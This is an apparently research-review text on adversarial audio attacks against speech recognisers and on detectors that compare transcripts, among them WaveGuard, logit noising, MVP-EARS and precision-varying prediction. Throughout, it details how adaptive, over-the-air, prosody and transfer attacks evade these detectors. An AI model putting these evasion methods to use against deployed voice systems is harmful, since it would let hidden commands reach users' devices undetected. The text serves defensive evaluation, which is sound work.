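Quantisation's AUC of 0.11 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The transcript distance still helped separate adversarial recordings from ordinary speech, but it tended to rank them in reverse, because the transcripts of adversarial recordings had come to change less under quantisation than those of ordinary speech.

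The attack optimised each adversarial clip, but not the benign ones, to give the same transcript before and after rounding, and 81 of the 100 adversarial clips had a distance of zero. Even with as many ties as an AUC of 0.11 allows, the benign clip's transcript changed more than the adversarial clip's in at least 78% of benign-adversarial pairs. Rounding must therefore have changed the transcripts of most benign clips by at least one letter.

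A defender could reverse the rule and flag recordings whose transcripts barely change, which would score 0.89 on these clips. The reversed rule would also flag clear, well-recorded speech, because its transcript often stays the same after a transformation. An attacker could evade the rule by accepting one or two wrong letters in the second transcript.

### How loud the perturbations were

The loudness figures are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the perturbation's peak amplitude to the speech's, so every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. At −45 dB, the perturbation peaks at about half a per cent of the speech's peak, and few listeners would notice it under a voice. At −15 dB, it peaks at about 18 per cent.

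To evade each detector, an attacker had to make the perturbation louder than −45.3 dB. The increase was about 1 dB for the filters, 9 dB for quantisation and 13 dB for downsampling. The perturbations that beat quantisation and downsampling were still quieter than −31 dB, a level Carlini and Wagner compare to the background noise of a quiet room. The mel spectrogram and LPC required an increase of about 30 dB, which is roughly thirty times the amplitude.

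Hussain and colleagues conclude that an attacker can get past these two only with perturbations that people can hear. They infer this from the loudness figures, not from a listening test. A listener would notice noise at −15 dB, though the speech would probably still be easy to follow. Opinions differ on the limit, and Yang and colleagues put the upper end of the tolerable range at −15 dB, which both attacks just meet.

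A perturbation's peak is also only a crude measure of how noticeable it is. A steady hiss is obvious in every pause, while a perturbation with the same peak that gets louder and quieter with the voice is much harder to notice. The attack on WaveGuard used neither Zhang and colleagues' shaping nor Qin and colleagues' masking, so combining either method with the two-transcript search might make the perturbation less noticeable at the same peak.

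### How far the claim of robustness holds

Hussain and colleagues count a transformation as broken when the AUC falls to 0.5 or below. By that standard, the mel spectrogram and LPC hold until the average peak exceeds 2,000. A real attacker can stop much earlier, because the second transcript only has to be within the threshold distance of the target. The threshold was 0.33 for the mel spectrogram and 0.38 for LPC, so about a third of the characters can be wrong.

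With perturbations capped at 1,000, no clip gave the exact command after either transformation, yet the LPC detector missed 55 of the 100 attacks. Of these 100, 72 gave the exact command before the transformation, so at least $72 + 55 - 100 = 27$ both delivered the command and escaped detection. The perturbations were at −23.5 dB, 7 dB quieter than the level at which LPC is reported to break. The mel detector missed 32 attacks, but the published figures do not show how many of those had delivered the exact command.

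The search may also have been weaker than necessary. Without a detector, a peak of 81 produced the target phrase every time. With the mel spectrogram in the search and a cap of 500, about six times that peak, the untransformed recording produced the phrase only 34 per cent of the time. The second loss evidently interfered with the first. An attacker could try different weights, more steps or several starting points. The attack's rule for getting quieter also never applied at caps of 500 and 1,000, because it required an exact match on both transcripts. The peaks above 2,000 are therefore best read as an upper bound on what an attacker needs.

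A weak attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. Hussain and colleagues first attacked LPC with a crude gradient estimate that treated the transformation as if it changed nothing. They raised the cap on the perturbation from 2,000 to 16,000, at which point it was 2 dB louder than the speech, and the detector still classified every recording correctly. But an attacker allowed to add that much sound could nearly drown out the speaker with a plain recording of the command, so the search must have missed perturbations that would have worked. Even in the transcripts made before the transformation, about a third of the target phrase's characters were wrong. With a proper gradient, the attack defeated the same detector at a peak of about 2,200. Prescott and colleagues found that neural codecs also looked robust until the attack used a smoother approximation.

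To their credit, Hussain and colleagues found and reported this themselves. Their results still leave open whether a better approximation of mel reconstruction would lower that transformation's breaking point too. They computed the attack's gradient through a differentiable copy of the phase estimation, while the detector ran the original code, and any mismatch between the two would have weakened the attack.

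The attacker knew LPC's random noise because it was fixed, but a deployed detector could draw new noise each time. The attacker would then have to find a perturbation that works for most draws, typically by averaging gradients over many of them, which is slower and probably needs a louder perturbation. Making the perturbation louder does not help an attacker who has not planned for the transformation. Hussain and colleagues took ordinary perturbations made against the undefended recogniser and scaled them up to a peak of 8,000, more than half the peak of the speech. The AUC stayed at 0.99 for both the mel spectrogram and LPC, because the second transcript remained far from the target.

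A hundred clips are enough to distinguish a score of 0.97 from 0.45, but the gap between 0.97 for the mel spectrogram and 0.94 for LPC could be chance. The evidence is also narrow because all the informed attacks used one optimisation method and targeted DeepSpeech. None targeted Lingvo, the second recogniser in the earlier test. Of the two transformations that held up, Hussain and colleagues recommend the mel spectrogram for voice assistants because it caught the largest share of the informed attacks when they allowed almost no false alarms.

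### Are transcripts harder to control than image labels?

Attackers had broken most defences of this kind for images by 2021, but Hussain and colleagues argue that attacking speech recognition is a different task. An attack on an image classifier only has to put the original and the transformed image in the same class. An attack on a speech recogniser has to produce the right symbol in every frame of both the original and the transformed audio, and in a recurrent network each frame's output also depends on the other frames. They argue that this is why they had to add a significant amount of perturbation even against simple transformations.

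WaveGuard's own table supports this explanation only for some transformations. The filters raised the average peak only slightly, from 81 to 92, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only 12 per cent more to control two transcripts at once when the transformation was a cut. If the length of the transcript were the main obstacle, it should have hindered the attacks in those cases too.

The attacker also has far more samples to adjust than characters to control, since a five-second clip has 80,000 samples and "browse to evil dot com" has 22 characters. The attacker can choose a short phrase, and the detection threshold allows some errors in the transcript. WaveGuard's robustness seems to depend more on how much of the attacker's signal the transformation destroys than on how many characters the attacker has to control. The mel spectrogram and LPC transformations destroy most of that signal, which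 explains their results better than any general property of transcripts.

### When nobody is listening

Even if an attacker needs a perturbation at −15 dB to get past the detector, this protects users only if someone hears the perturbation and suspects an attack. A phone may be in an empty room, and a transcription service may process thousands of hours of uploaded audio that no employee plays. When people are present, they are used to noise from televisions, traffic and bad loudspeakers, so a listener who notices a hiss behind a voice has little reason to suspect a command.

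The attack on commercial speech platforms in *ALIF* disguises a spoken command by distorting it rather than making it quiet. The distortion is meant to leave the words clear to a recogniser but not to people. Twenty volunteers rated the intelligibility of 32 such clips at an average of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, and got 80 per cent of the words wrong when they tried to write them down. The five native English speakers understood more, with a word error rate of 55 per cent, and several of the paper's reviewers found the clips easy to understand. At its best settings, the attack got its command through to Amazon's Echo and Microsoft's Cortana 69 per cent of the time on average, with up to ten attempts for each command.

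If nobody is listening, the attacker doesn't need adversarial audio and can simply play the command in a clear synthetic voice. The two transcripts will agree, so comparing them won't detect the attack. Speaker verification or a confirmation prompt is better suited to stopping it. Comparing transcripts is useful mainly where someone is present and might react to an audible command, or where a person may later play the file. In those settings, forcing the attacker up from −45 to −15 dB helps, though how much depends on how attentive the listener is.

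A loud perturbation may also help a second detector catch the attack. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues proposed a detector that examines the recogniser's output probabilities, and then attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. The successful attacks were loud, averaging between about −18 and −5 dB across seven recognisers. They then passed each recording through a low-pass filter and a noise remover and compared the transcripts before and after. This comparison classified 88 to 97 per cent of recordings correctly on average, depending on which version of their detector the attack was designed to beat. With noisy benign speech, the range was 86 to 95 per cent. However, these attacks were not designed to beat the filter. An attacker who knew about it could include it in the search for a perturbation, as Hussain and colleagues did with their own filters, which made the perturbation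 1 dB louder.

### Attacks that change the voice instead of adding noise

The trade-off between loudness and detection applies to attackers who add a signal to a recording. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the prosody of the speech, which is its pitch, rhythm and stress. A generative model takes a recording and a list of prosody settings and produces the same words in the same voice with the new prosody. A genetic algorithm searches for promising settings, and an estimated gradient then refines them. The attack uses only the transcript that the recogniser returns. Against five recognisers, including services from Google and Microsoft, it produced the target phrase 85 per cent of the time, after an average of about 1,160 queries.

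Yu and colleagues tested the cutting detector, not WaveGuard. The detector's AUC was 0.534, close to guessing, on 100 prosody attacks and 0.92 on 100 attacks that added noise to the same recordings. Both sets targeted the same transcripts, so the difference cannot come from how much the attacker changed the text. A more likely reason is that an oddly stressed syllable stays just as odd after the rest of the sentence is cut, so the recogniser makes the same mistake both times, as it did with Kenansville.

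The prosody attack also degraded speech less than Carlini and Wagner's attack in a listening study with 168 people. Participants got 4.7 per cent of the words wrong in the prosody clips, 2.2 per cent in the originals and 18.8 per cent in the Carlini and Wagner clips. They rated the quality at 3.6, 3.8 and 1.9 out of 5 respectively. The study used only four clips of each kind, but the gap between the two attacks is wide. The prosody attack succeeds less often when the target phrase is far from what the speaker said. "Open the door" always worked, while "transfer evil a thousand dollars" worked 73 per cent of the time.

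WaveGuard's performance against prosody attacks is unknown. None of its five transformations changes the timing of the words, so any part of an attack that relies on rhythm should have the same effect on the second transcript as on the first. But LPC discards the pitch, which might disrupt some of these attacks.

### Later tests of the comparison

In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) also wanted to spoil transcripts, in their case to protect phone and internet calls from automated surveillance. Their tool, AudioShield, encodes speech with a neural network, adds one fixed perturbation to the encoded version, and decodes the result. Like Yu and colleagues, they tested only the cutting detector. They compared AudioShield with three attacks that add a fixed perturbation directly to the waveform, including the universal attack by Neekhara and colleagues.

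The paper's explanation of the scores is inconsistent, because it treats a low value first as easy detection and then as hard detection. If the scores are ordinary AUCs, they depend mostly on where the defender cuts the clip. With the cut a quarter of the way through, the detector performed at about chance level on all four attacks, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.51. AUCs rose to between 0.74 and 0.81 with the cut at the halfway point, and to between 0.88 and 0.95 at three-quarters. A quarter of a short clip may contain only a word or two, which leaves little text to compare.

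At its default strength, AudioShield evaded the detector hardly any better than Neekhara and colleagues' 2019 attack. The detector's AUC was 0.74 for AudioShield and 0.76 for the earlier attack when the defender kept half of the recording, and 0.88 for both when the defender kept three-quarters. Weaker settings lowered AudioShield's AUCs to 0.65 and 0.74 but also spoiled fewer transcripts. Unlike prosody attacks, these perturbations remain reasonably detectable if the defender keeps most of the recording.

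Few independent tests have measured how well WaveGuard detects attacks. *Catch Me If You Can* also tested it on Kenansville and found an AUC of 0.65. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tried WaveGuard's transformations on several published attacks and counted a success whenever the transformation changed the transcript or the identified speaker. Downsampling and mel reconstruction succeeded on most attacks but noticeably degraded the sound. Because this count covers only attacks, it gives no false alarm rate, and a transformation that degrades the sound is likely to change transcripts of ordinary speech too.

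None of these tests used attacks tuned to WaveGuard. For the mel spectrogram and LPC, the only measurements against an informed attacker are still those Hussain and colleagues made on DeepSpeech in 2021.

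## Attacks played through a loudspeaker, and adding noise inside the recogniser

Most of the attacks so far were given to the recogniser as audio files. A voice assistant listens through a microphone, so an attacker has to play the recording aloud to command one, which researchers call an over-the-air attack. The loudspeaker and microphone lose some frequencies and add noise. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) also lists overlapping sounds and reflections from surfaces among the effects an attack has to withstand.

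Playing a recording in a room therefore alters it much as a detector's transformation does. Fragile perturbations stop working before they reach the recogniser, and those that still work have already survived filtering, echo and noise, so a mild transformation may not disrupt them. Playback also makes ordinary speech harder to transcribe, so benign transcripts change more under the transformation, while those of the surviving attacks change unusually little.

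### A perturbation that survives the room

Yakura and Sakuma (2018) report in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* that Carlini and Wagner's attack did not work at all when played aloud. They kept its optimisation method but simulated playback during the search. Their attack limits the perturbation to 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, a range ordinary equipment reproduces well, and adds random noise at every step. It optimises the perturbation to work on average across 615 impulse responses, each a measurement of how a particular room echoes a single click.

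They hid three phrases ("hello world", "open the door" and "ok google") in two four-second pieces of music, a Bach cello suite and a pop song. They played each clip ten times from half a metre away in a meeting room, and ten times over FM radio. For all six combinations of music and phrase, they found a perturbation that made DeepSpeech output the exact phrase every time, both in the room and over the radio.

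These perturbations were loud. The music had between 1.05 and 22 times the energy of the perturbation (0.2 to 13.4 dB), depending on the phrase and the piece. When Yakura and Sakuma did not simulate the echoes, the "hello world" attack still worked, but it took a louder perturbation, with more than twice the energy of the music.

Some listeners noticed the noise, but they didn't recognise it as speech. Yakura and Sakuma played each clip to 25 people, and 32 to 56 per cent of them heard something abnormal, which one compared to a bad Skype connection. Nobody made out the hidden phrase, and when given eight phrases to choose from, at most 8 per cent picked the right one.

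Reliable over-the-air attacks are still hard to make. The attack in Protopopov's *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) produced the exact target phrase in at most four of ten playbacks, and the perturbation was still audible as noise.

### Filters and artificial echo

*Acoustic-decoy* (Kwon and Yoon, 2020) describes one of the simpler comparison detectors, which applies a low-pass filter, reduces the recording to 8 bits per sample, or cuts out the silences, and then compares the transcripts. The similarity rate for adversarial clips fell to 6.21 per cent with the filter, 1.27 per cent with 8-bit samples and 0.66 per cent with the silences removed. Kwon and Yoon report a success rate of 97 per cent for the detector. The preliminary version, *POSTER* (2019), used DeepSpeech and clips from Common Voice.

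A low-pass filter is poorly suited to detecting Yakura and Sakuma's attack because it removes high frequencies, and their perturbation has nothing above 4,000 Hz. A filter that keeps speech intelligible must let through most of the frequencies below that. Park and colleagues expected this weakness, since many over-the-air attackers already account for filtering.

They also describe a detector that makes larger changes, by adding artificial echo. It works as follows:

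1. Apply the impulse response of a randomly chosen room to the recording.
2. Find the pauses in the speech and fill them with random noise.
3. Transcribe the result, and repeat with several other rooms.
4. Compare each transcript with the transcript of the original recording.

With four rooms, the recogniser has to run five times per recording. A recording that has been played aloud already carries the echo of a real room, and the detector adds another. Yakura and Sakuma's search averaged across 615 rooms but simulated only one at a time, so their perturbation probably can't withstand the double echo.

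### Adding noise to the character scores

Park and colleagues add noise to the recogniser's scores instead of the audio. Their detector, logit noising, adds a random number to every character's raw score (its logit) in each frame, decodes the noisy scores into text, and measures the character error rate against the normal transcript. It does this four times with fresh noise and flags the recording if the average error rate exceeds the threshold. The network runs only once because the detector repeats only the noising and decoding.

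This relies on the pattern they had found in DeepSpeech, where the top character's lead over the runner-up clustered around 4 to 6 points in adversarial clips and was often larger in ordinary speech. Noise is more likely to overturn a small lead. If the lead is $c$ and the detector adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both scores, the difference between the two noise values has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The chance that the runner-up overtakes the leader is then

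$$P(c) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{c}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $\sigma = 3$, a lead of 4 points is overturned 17 per cent of the time, a lead of 6 points 8 per cent, and a lead of 10 points 1 per cent.

Any of the other characters can overtake the leader, not only the runner-up. Park and colleagues combine the chances as

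$$P_{\text{total}} = 1 - \prod_{k \ge 2} \big(1 - P_{1,k}\big)$$

where $P_{1,k}$ is the chance that the character in place $k$ overtakes the one in first place, averaged over the leads found in that kind of recording. Suppose that in one frame of an adversarial clip the nearest three rivals are 4, 5 and 6 points behind. The total is then about 33 per cent. If they are 10, 12 and 14 points behind, it is about 1 per cent. The formula treats the rivals as independent, although they all benefit when the leader's own score happens to drop, so it somewhat overstates the total.

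Park and colleagues calculated this probability from 50 recordings of each kind. At $\sigma = 3$, it was 0.02 for ordinary speech fed in as files and 0.24 for ordinary speech played aloud and re-recorded. It was 0.40 for the set of attacks fed in as files and 0.45 for a separate set played aloud. Playback thus roughly halves the difference the detector depends on. More noise does not restore it. At $\sigma = 5$, the probabilities rose to 0.39 and 0.46 for ordinary speech, and to 0.71 and 0.75 for the attacks.

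Changing a frame does not always change the text, because a letter usually spans several frames and the language model corrects some errors. In an example from Park and colleagues' conference slides, noise changed the benign transcript "good night husband" to "goed night usband", a CER of 0.11. The adversarial transcript "open the door" became "oendkdd dfkieie s", a CER of about 1.

They chose the noise level and threshold together, using 100 benign and 100 adversarial recordings, half of each played aloud:

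| Noise level $\sigma$ | CER threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 4 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 16 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 14 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

They settled on a noise level of 3 and a threshold of 0.60, about twice the thresholds that WaveGuard used. The high threshold allows for the errors that this much noise causes in transcripts of ordinary audio.

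### Five detectors on the same recordings

Park and colleagues then compared logit noising with their own versions of the low-pass filter, the echo detector and the cutting detector, which transcribes the opening of a recording on its own. The recogniser was DeepSpeech. For the main over-the-air test, they added Yakura and Sakuma's attack (labelled "Hiromu" in the paper) to 500 spoken sentences instead of music. They played the altered and original sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a phone.

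The table gives the false alarm rate followed by the miss rate. The second column covers an attack by Taori and colleagues that does not need gradients from inside the recogniser. Its clips averaged 2.2 seconds, while those in the first and third columns averaged 4.6 seconds. The last column gives only misses, on 16 published recordings from another over-the-air attack, Metamorph.

| Detector | Carlini and Wagner, files | Taori, short files | Yakura and Sakuma, played aloud | Metamorph, missed |
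|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% | 0% / 98.6% | 16 of 16 |
| Cut at 1/2 | 1.2% / 14.2% | 23.0% / 7.6% | 5.4% / 58.8% | 11 of 16 |
| Cut at 4/5 | 0.6% / 7.8% | 20.0% / 2.2% | 0.6% / 61.2% | 9 of 16 |
| Artificial echo, four rooms | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 2.0% / 10.6% | 7 of 16 |
| Logit noising | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.6% / 1.4% | 1 of 16 |

The filter caught all of Carlini and Wagner's attacks but only seven of the 500 attacks played aloud. A detector tested only on audio files could therefore appear perfect but miss nearly all attacks played through a loudspeaker.

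Cutting missed about 60 per cent of the attacks played aloud. It also flagged 20 to 23 per cent of the short benign clips, compared with about 1 per cent of the longer ones when both were fed in as files. Half of a 2.2-second clip produces little text to compare, and many voice commands are about as short as these clips.

The echo detector came closest to logit noising, but it missed 53 attacks, compared with seven for logit noising. Averaging over several draws of noise contributed a little to logit noising's result. It missed ten of the 500 attacks with a single draw and two with eight draws, while the number of false alarms hardly changed.

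### What the comparison leaves open

The comparison favours logit noising because Park and colleagues tuned its noise level and threshold on recordings that included Yakura and Sakuma's attack played aloud, and they do not say whether they retuned the other detectors for playback. The filter raised no false alarms on the 500 benign recordings, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks with few false alarms. An ROC curve would have shown how much of the gap comes from the choice of threshold rather than the method.

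They also don't report how often the attacks still worked after playback. If some of the 500 attacks no longer produced their target phrase, the miss rates include recordings that could not have delivered a command.

They made all their own recordings with one loudspeaker and one phone, half a metre apart in a small room. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* cites attacks that worked from up to 6 metres away without a line of sight. More distance usually means more echo and noise, which would make this detector more likely to mistake ordinary speech for an attack. The Metamorph set is too small to add much reassurance, since one miss in 16 is compatible with a true miss rate of 30 per cent.

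Attacks hidden in music are another gap in the evidence, although Yakura and Sakuma originally used music. Park and colleagues say that logit noising detects song-based attacks well, but they report a *miss* rate of 98.11 per cent, by which they probably meant the share it caught. They did not measure false alarms on songs.

A broader test comes from speaker verification, where the mainstream approach is to compare the system's score before and after cleaning the audio, according to *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). The paper's dataset holds 628,000 samples and covers eight verification models, three playback devices and three recording devices. Its proposed detector, which does not compare scores, had an equal error rate (the rate at which false alarms and misses are equally common) of 11.2 per cent. Because the task is different, this figure does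 not directly measure how well logit noising works, but it is much higher than the error rates of around 1 per cent that Park and colleagues found in one room.

### Why WaveGuard's result does not settle the matter

WaveGuard had already been tested on Qin and colleagues' robust attack, which was designed for playback in rooms. Four of its five transformations, including a filter, separated that attack from benign speech with an AUC of 1.00. The filter's result seems to contradict the low-pass filter's 98.6 per cent miss rate.

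But the two tests differ in almost everything else. Hussain and colleagues fed the Qin recordings into Lingvo as files, so playback in a room had not eliminated the weaker perturbations. Even so, the Qin attack had reached its target less than half the time. Yakura and Sakuma also trained their attack against band-pass filtering and noise, and it was loud enough to work on every playback in their own test. The filters differed too. WaveGuard's filters turn down everything outside a band centred on the speaker's voice, which for many voices would remove a large part of the range from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz.

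WaveGuard might therefore do much better than the low-pass filter on attacks played aloud. Its mel spectrogram and LPC transformations look the most promising, since they rebuild the sound instead of filtering it. Park and colleagues did not compare logit noising with any of WaveGuard's reconstruction methods, so their results do not show whether it is better than the strongest audio transformation.

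### An attacker who knows about the noise

Park and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They predicted that one would be difficult and require a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to produce the target phrase while also widening the leads in every frame.

A year later, *Evading Logits-Based Detections to Audio Adversarial Examples by Logits-Traction Attack* (2022) reported one that worked. It reduced the detector's accuracy on LibriSpeech to 52.1 per cent, about the same as guessing on equal numbers of benign and adversarial clips. The attack raised the perturbation's energy by only 0.7 dB on average compared with Carlini and Wagner's method in the same experiment. But the reported signal-to-noise ratios are about −7 dB for both, which would give the perturbation more than four times the energy of the speech and make it noticeable to any listener. The attack was also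 tested on audio files, so the result does not show that it would still work after playback.

In the same experiments, logit noising also missed 37.6 per cent of ordinary, non-adaptive Carlini and Wagner attacks, whereas Park and colleagues had reported no misses. *Evading Logits-Based Detections to Audio Adversarial Examples by Logits-Traction Attack* attributes the difference to the target phrases. Park and colleagues had used only seven, while the later experiments drew on 100. The later experiments also used a newer version of DeepSpeech, whose scores may be on a different scale, so a noise level of 3 may no longer have been suitable.

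The detector raised too many false alarms on Common Voice, which volunteers record on their own equipment. The benign clips it flagged were mostly quiet or of poor quality, and DeepSpeech had transcribed them chaotically. This fits the rise from 0.02 to 0.24 that Park and colleagues saw when they played clean speech aloud. Logit noising measures how uncertain the recogniser's output is, and a bad microphone can increase that uncertainty as much as an attack can.

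The 2022 paper argues that these false alarms would do little harm in practice, because a voice assistant needs to run the detector only when the transcript is a command it could carry out, and chaotic transcripts rarely would be. This restriction would reduce false alarms for any of the comparison detectors, but not when a real command comes through a poor microphone and is transcribed correctly by a narrow margin.

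## Changing the recogniser's numerical precision: a 2026 test on newer models

A detector can also give the unchanged recording to a different recogniser. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) borrows this idea from multiversion programming, a method for making software reliable that dates from 1977. Several teams write the same program independently, and the system runs every version and compares the results. The teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a fault in one version shows up as a disagreement. Modern airliners use this method in their flight-control software.

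Speech recognisers suit this approach because different companies build them separately to do the same job. MVP-EARS, a detector by Zeng and colleagues, compares the transcript from the recogniser under attack with those of one or more others. In one of their examples, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't", but an attack made DeepSpeech 0.1.0 write "a sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's cloud services transcribed the clip correctly. DeepSpeech 0.1.1, an update with the same architecture, wrote "I wish you live".

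The test of MVP-EARS used 2,400 ordinary LibriSpeech clips and 2,400 targeted attacks on DeepSpeech 0.1.0. Three quarters of the attacks used Carlini and Wagner's method. The rest used Taori and colleagues' gradient-free method, which could hide only two words per clip. A classifier trained on the similarity scores between transcripts got 99.88 per cent of clips right when it compared DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with all three other recognisers. It raised false alarms on 0.04 per cent of ordinary clips and missed 0.21 per cent of attacks. With DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as the only comparison, it still got 99.56 per cent of clips right.

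The extra recogniser has to be accurate, though. With Kaldi, an open-source system that transcribed the benign clips poorly, detection accuracy fell below 80 per cent.

### When one attack fools several recognisers

MVP-EARS depends on attacks not transferring, meaning that a clip made to fool one recogniser fails on the others. The evidence in 2018 supported this assumption. Zeng and colleagues tried to make clips that fooled two recognisers by running one attack on top of another, but none worked on both. They also found that some published attacks on Kaldi stopped working when they changed one of its settings.

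They also simulated what would happen if attacks did transfer, by mixing similarity scores from benign and adversarial clips. A classifier trained only on ordinary attacks caught between 30 and 65 per cent of simulated attacks that fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and two of the other three recognisers. Training on such simulated attacks raised accuracy to 97.2 per cent, with 3.5 per cent false alarms. But the simulated attacks always failed to fool one recogniser.

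Real attacks have since begun to transfer. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) studied recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, which first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts. They optimised each perturbation against two of these at once, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, then tested the clips on 12 others. They measured success as 1 minus the WER between the output and the attacker's phrase.

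| Recognisers tested | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same audiobook collections as the attacked models | 50–81% |
| Two pretrained on other or broader collections | 20–22% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% |

A detector that pairs two recognisers from the top row therefore loses much of its protection, though not all of it. The attack scored 88 per cent on the large wav2vec 2.0 model it was optimised against and 81 per cent on the largest HuBERT model. Their transcripts therefore differed from the attacker's phrase by about 12 and 19 errors per hundred words, and from each other by at most about 31. On clean speech the two would differ by at most about 4. A strict threshold could still catch many of these clips, but not the ones where both recognisers wrote the whole phrase. Olivier and colleagues did not run a detector, so the real miss rate is unknown.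 Their results suggest choosing the second recogniser by how it was trained, since two products from different companies may share the same kind of pretraining.

Fine-tuning a public model does not make it different enough either. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked public versions of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, a multilingual recogniser. They then ran the same files through copies they had fine-tuned on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The copies' average WER rose from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. In a separate test, the WER under attack was about 82 per cent after 1,000 hours of fine-tuning on Polish, only 4 or 5 points lower than after 30 hours.

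Nafez and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. Comparing transcripts from the public model and its fine-tuned copy might still detect these attacks, because the two corrupted transcripts may differ. This is less certain with Whisper, which in one of their examples transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit thanking the viewer for watching. Two versions of Whisper could plausibly produce the same stock phrase, and a detector would count that as agreement.

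Untargeted attacks can also transfer between recognisers of different designs. Liao and colleagues optimised their vocoder attack only on a small Whisper model. It produced WERs of 53 per cent on the large Whisper model and 40 and 42 per cent on two CTC recognisers.

### One recogniser in three number formats

In *Precision-Varying Prediction*, Pizarro and colleagues present a detector that runs the same network on the same recording three times, changing only the number format used for the arithmetic. It therefore doesn't need a second recogniser.

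These formats store a number much as scientific notation does, with one bit for its sign, some for its size (the exponent) and some for its digits (the mantissa). A format with fewer mantissa bits has wider gaps between the numbers it can represent.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.008 |

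FP32 can hold 1.003 almost exactly, while FP16 rounds it to about 1.0029 and BF16 rounds it to 1. Engineers use the 16-bit formats because they are faster and need less memory. Current graphics cards support all three formats. Software often rounds the numbers it multiplies but adds up the products in FP32, which keeps the errors small.

Each rounding error is tiny, but a recogniser makes many of them while converting the waveform to text, and together they shift the final scores slightly. An attacker's phrase scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so this shift can be enough to displace it, but it should rarely change the transcript of ordinary speech.

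Error rates on clean LibriSpeech recordings support the second half of this explanation. Whisper, trained in FP32, got 2.03 per cent of words wrong in all three formats, and the CTC model trained in FP32 got between 2.04 and 2.05 per cent wrong.

The exception was a seq2seq recogniser that Pizarro and colleagues had trained in FP16. Its WER rose from 2.9 per cent in FP16 to 5.75 per cent in BF16, although they call the differences between formats negligible. The share of sentences with at least one error rose from 32 to 59 per cent, so the change of format must have altered at least 27 per cent of the transcripts. Anyone who deploys the detector first needs to check how much a change of format alters their own model's transcripts.

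The detector's score is the average WER over every pair of transcripts:

$$D(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{WER}\big(f_{p_i}(x),\, f_{p_j}(x)\big)$$

Here $f_p(x)$ is the transcript in format $p$, and $K$ is the number of formats. If FP32 and FP16 give the same five words and BF16 changes two of them, the error rates for the three pairs are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, and the score is about 0.27. The detector fits a normal distribution to the scores of benign recordings and flags any recording whose score is too far from it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

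### Results on four recogniser designs

Pizarro and colleagues compared this detector with noise flooding, cutting and DistriBlock, their own earlier detector, which reads the recogniser's output probabilities. They used four designs:

- a CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0
- a sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model with recurrent layers
- a Transformer with a language model
- Whisper

They trained each design once in each format, giving 12 English recognisers. For each one they made 200 targeted attacks, 100 with Carlini and Wagner's method and 100 that hide the perturbation under louder sounds. The table gives the range of AUCs across the three versions of each design.

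| Recogniser | Precision-Varying Prediction | Noise flooding | Cutting | DistriBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0.91–0.95 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.99 |
| seq2seq | 0.91–0.98 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.75–0.78 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.77–0.86 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.94–0.99 |

Changing the precision worked well on the CTC and seq2seq models but was the weakest of the four methods on every Transformer and Whisper model. This is a serious drawback because many current recognisers resemble the Transformer and Whisper designs more than the other two.

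Cutting did surprisingly well for a detector from 2018, beating DistriBlock by 0.01 on two of the three Whisper models. However, the test left out the very short utterances on which cutting fails, and Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated it with little extra noise. The comparison did not include WaveGuard, so its mel spectrogram and LPC detectors remain untested against attacks on Whisper.

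The low scores have a simple cause. Benign transcripts almost never change between formats, so nearly all of them score exactly 0. If a share $m$ of the attacks also scores 0, those attacks tie with the benign clips, and ties count as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx (1-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}m = 1 - \tfrac{m}{2}$$

The hidden-perturbation attack on the Transformer trained in FP32 gave an AUC of 0.64, which implies that about 72 per cent of the attacks produced the same text in all three formats. The transcripts support this estimate, as about 71 per cent of the clips still gave the attacker's exact phrase after the switch to BF16. No threshold can catch attacks whose text stays the same without also flagging nearly everything else.

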